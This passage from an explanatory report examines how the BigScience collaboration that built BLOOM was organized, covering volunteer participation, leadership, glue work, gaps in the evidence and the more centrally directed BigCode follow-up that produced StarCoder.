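If all 24 respondents answered that question, "almost 70%" probably means 16 people. Even if the organizers had picked the respondents at random, the true share among all participants could plausibly have been from 47% to 82%. But people chose whether to reply, and those who had lost interest had little reason to, so the survey can't show how satisfied participants were in general.

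The survey is more useful as evidence of problems. A few replies are enough to show that some people struggled after joining late, and neither the respondents nor the organizers, who published the complaints, had any obvious wish to make the project look bad.

### What the organizers would have handled differently

In late 2022, Akiki and colleagues presented their case study at a workshop on research collaborations at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. As organizers, they had firsthand knowledge of the project but were also judging their own work. Three of the seven authors, including Wolf, worked at Hugging Face.

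Organizers considered the project a success and credited this partly to the effort to recruit people from around the world and from many fields. By their count, it produced at least 16 papers besides ROOTS and BLOOM, and it led to new collaborations between people who might otherwise never have met. They also thought they could have handled several trade-offs better.

At various points, the organizers discussed whether to make BigScience a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff. They kept it informal, partly because setting up an organization would have taken too long. Informality helped some people in industry to join, but it made joining harder for people at companies whose lawyers had a strong say in what employees did, presumably because the lawyers had no organization to sign an agreement with. Akiki and colleagues do not estimate how many people BigScience gained or lost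 this way.

BigScience had no money for wages or for expenses such as licence fees. All its work depended on people who believed in the project or hoped to gain something from it, such as a publication, training or a job. These rewards probably suited some participants better than others. For example, a paper at an AI conference can help a doctoral student's career but may do little for a librarian's.

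According to Linåker and colleagues, a developer from Masakhane, the African language community, advised other projects to ask contributors how they would like to be recognized or compensated. BigScience could have asked this, but it had only recognition to offer.

Studying the technical and social sides of language models together gave people from different disciplines a rare chance to work directly with one another. It also added to the dependencies between tasks that made the project hard to plan. The organizers attributed much of this difficulty to the project's novelty, since they did not know at the start how many people would join or what expertise they would bring.

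They hoped that future projects would work out the research areas and the dependencies between them earlier. This makes sense for tasks that every such project needs, such as setting rules for data before collecting any. It is harder to apply to other work, because a project that invites newcomers to propose their own groups can't know what they will propose.

The organizers wanted to be able to change the project in response to participants' feedback, and thought this was necessary for real inclusion. As a result, nobody could plan very far ahead. The organizers said planning would have been even harder without the two programme managers from Hugging Face, and strongly recommended that future projects put significant resources into such roles early.

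Masakhane's experience supports this recommendation. It had relied on volunteers to manage its community, but they moved on when their lives or work changed, so it decided to hire a community manager. The BigScience survey also supports the recommendation, since respondents wanted more steering, although they may have meant clearer decisions about research as well as better administration.

### Watching, contributing and leading

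In January 2023, Ding and colleagues published their comparison of BigScience with two other volunteer communities. One was The Turing Way, in which more than 400 people were writing a handbook on good practice in data science. The other was a Mozilla Festival working group on trustworthy AI, which had a similar number of members. They joined projects that the group's leaders had selected.

The leaders of these communities told Ding and colleagues that many members "lurked", meaning they listened to meetings or followed discussions without contributing. The leaders considered this normal and thought it gave newcomers a safe way to look around before contributing. Some of BigScience's untraced participants may therefore have got what they wanted just by following the project. Ding and colleagues do not report how many lurkers went on to contribute.

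BigScience and the Mozilla group had firm deadlines, so the available tasks changed as the work progressed, and a newcomer's chances of finding something to do depended on when they joined. The Turing Way could take new writers at any time, but they often had to learn GitHub first, so experienced members guided them through their first contributions. Pairing BigScience's latecomers with experienced members in a similar way might have helped them, although it would have taken time from members already working towards a deadline.

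The interviews also highlighted what Ding and colleagues call glue work, the programme and community management that keeps a dispersed group of volunteers working together. The three communities treated this work as a form of leadership. In BigScience and The Turing Way, hired staff handled funding and logistics and kept the projects moving during working hours, when most volunteers were at their other jobs.

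People usually became leaders because an existing leader invited them or because they had taken responsibility for an important piece of work. Sometimes this began with something as small as being asked for an opinion in a meeting. Others worked on a project for so long that everyone came to regard it as theirs. This informal route rewarded commitment, but it probably also favoured people whose employers let them spend working hours on BigScience.

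Official titles and credit on papers were especially valuable to members who did not think of themselves as technical. The titles and credit gave them a form of accreditation in AI that they could use elsewhere.

### Whose accounts are missing

Much of the research on how BigScience worked comes from a small group of people. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face co-wrote the case study and the comparison of three communities. Jennifer Ding of the Alan Turing Institute, which supports The Turing Way, led that comparison. She also co-wrote the interview study with Linåker, and so did another Hugging Face employee. These connections make the papers less independent of one another than their different lead authors might suggest. They don't make the findings wrong, and the interview study included an outsider's blunt criticism of BigScience's committees.

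None of the three papers reports interviews with people who left BigScience partway through. They could have left because of disagreement, too much work or a new job, and each reason would call for a different remedy. Readers can't tell which reason was most common from the experience of the people who stayed.

BigScience made room for criticism of the kind of technology it was building. In *You reap what you sow*, a paper in the proceedings of its closing workshop, Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) discussed the power dynamics of training large language models and urged researchers to keep the consequences in mind. The paper is mainly about the difficulty of testing for bias in many languages, so it shouldn't be read as a judgment of how BigScience treated its participants.

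### What people took to other projects

Contributors took code, infrastructure and techniques from BigScience to other organizations, including the AI companies Mistral and Cohere, according to Linåker and colleagues. An interviewee from Hugging Face said that lessons from BigScience also shaped the company's hub, where people share models and datasets, and its software for handling datasets and running models.

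The interviewee was in a good position to know, but the study does not identify particular features that came from BigScience. A developer at Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, praised the training logs that BigScience published for BLOOM and Meta published for OPT, describing them as hundreds of pages on everything that can go wrong. BigScience therefore helped people outside the project by recording its failures as well as by releasing a model.

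Some work on BLOOM and its data also continued. Developers added new languages to the model after most of BigScience had ended, and one built a multilingual chat demonstration. An Arabic data initiative found more sources by working with BigScience and carried on afterwards.

### BigCode

BigCode, the follow-up project on programming code, kept much of BigScience's approach but defined its leaders' role more clearly. It began with a conversation in Utrecht between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Harm de Vries, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow. BigScience had inspired de Vries, and he proposed that the two companies lead an open collaboration. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project worked.

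| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Informal collaboration | Research agreement between Hugging Face and ServiceNow |
| Computing | French public supercomputer | Clusters provided by the two companies |
| New groups | Participants could propose them; no formal test | Needed the steering committee's approval |
| Disputes | Consensus rule, with no published final step | Group's lead, then the steering committee |
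| Company staff | 12 to 45 people full-time, according to an interviewee | Equivalent of 6 people full-time |

BigCode's members first tried to settle disagreements among themselves. If they could not, they went to their working group's lead, who organized a discussion. The steering committee could contribute to the discussion and, as a last resort, break a tie. The *Organization* page on the project's website gives the same procedure.

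De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the steering committee, which managed research strategy and oversaw all the groups. The original core team that supported them came entirely from the two companies. Volunteers could join any group and take part in its decisions, but the sponsors' employees had the final say.

Hughes and colleagues say BigScience inspired BigCode, but they do not present BigCode's procedure for disputes as a response to problems at BigScience. The Hugging Face interviewee did not mention disputes either when talking about more direction and fewer experimental groups. BigCode's steering committee and funding resemble what respondents to the BigScience survey had asked for, though neither Hughes and colleagues nor the interviewee says the survey influenced the design.

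BigCode's schedule reflects this greater direction. The founders set out to build a model with 12 billion parameters that could match Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. ServiceNow spent several months collecting code before the official launch in September 2022. The community then trained a small model, SantaCoder, before training the much larger StarCoder models between January and April 2023. These had 15.5 billion parameters and matched or beat the version of Codex the project had chosen for comparison.

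BigCode had much of its data before the launch, so it avoided some of the parallel work that had made planning difficult for BigScience, but its volunteers had less influence over the initial collection. BigCode's task was also simpler in some respects, because it could get most of its data from GitHub, while BigScience had to find texts in dozens of languages. BigCode's smoother schedule is therefore not strong evidence that its governance was better.

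The sponsors could also pay for things that BigScience could not. Hugging Face spent $39,000 on crowd workers to label data, and ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on a members' meeting in New Orleans.

By May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants in 62 countries. That is about as many countries as in BigScience's larger counts, but little more than half as many people. Of these participants, 222 were in the United States, so the number of countries is again a poor measure of how evenly the project spread its work.

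Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers contributed at least as much time in total as the six full-time employees. That minimum, divided among more than 600 people, is less than half an hour a week each. BigCode probably had many silent members too, although it asked that everyone who joined be able to commit time.
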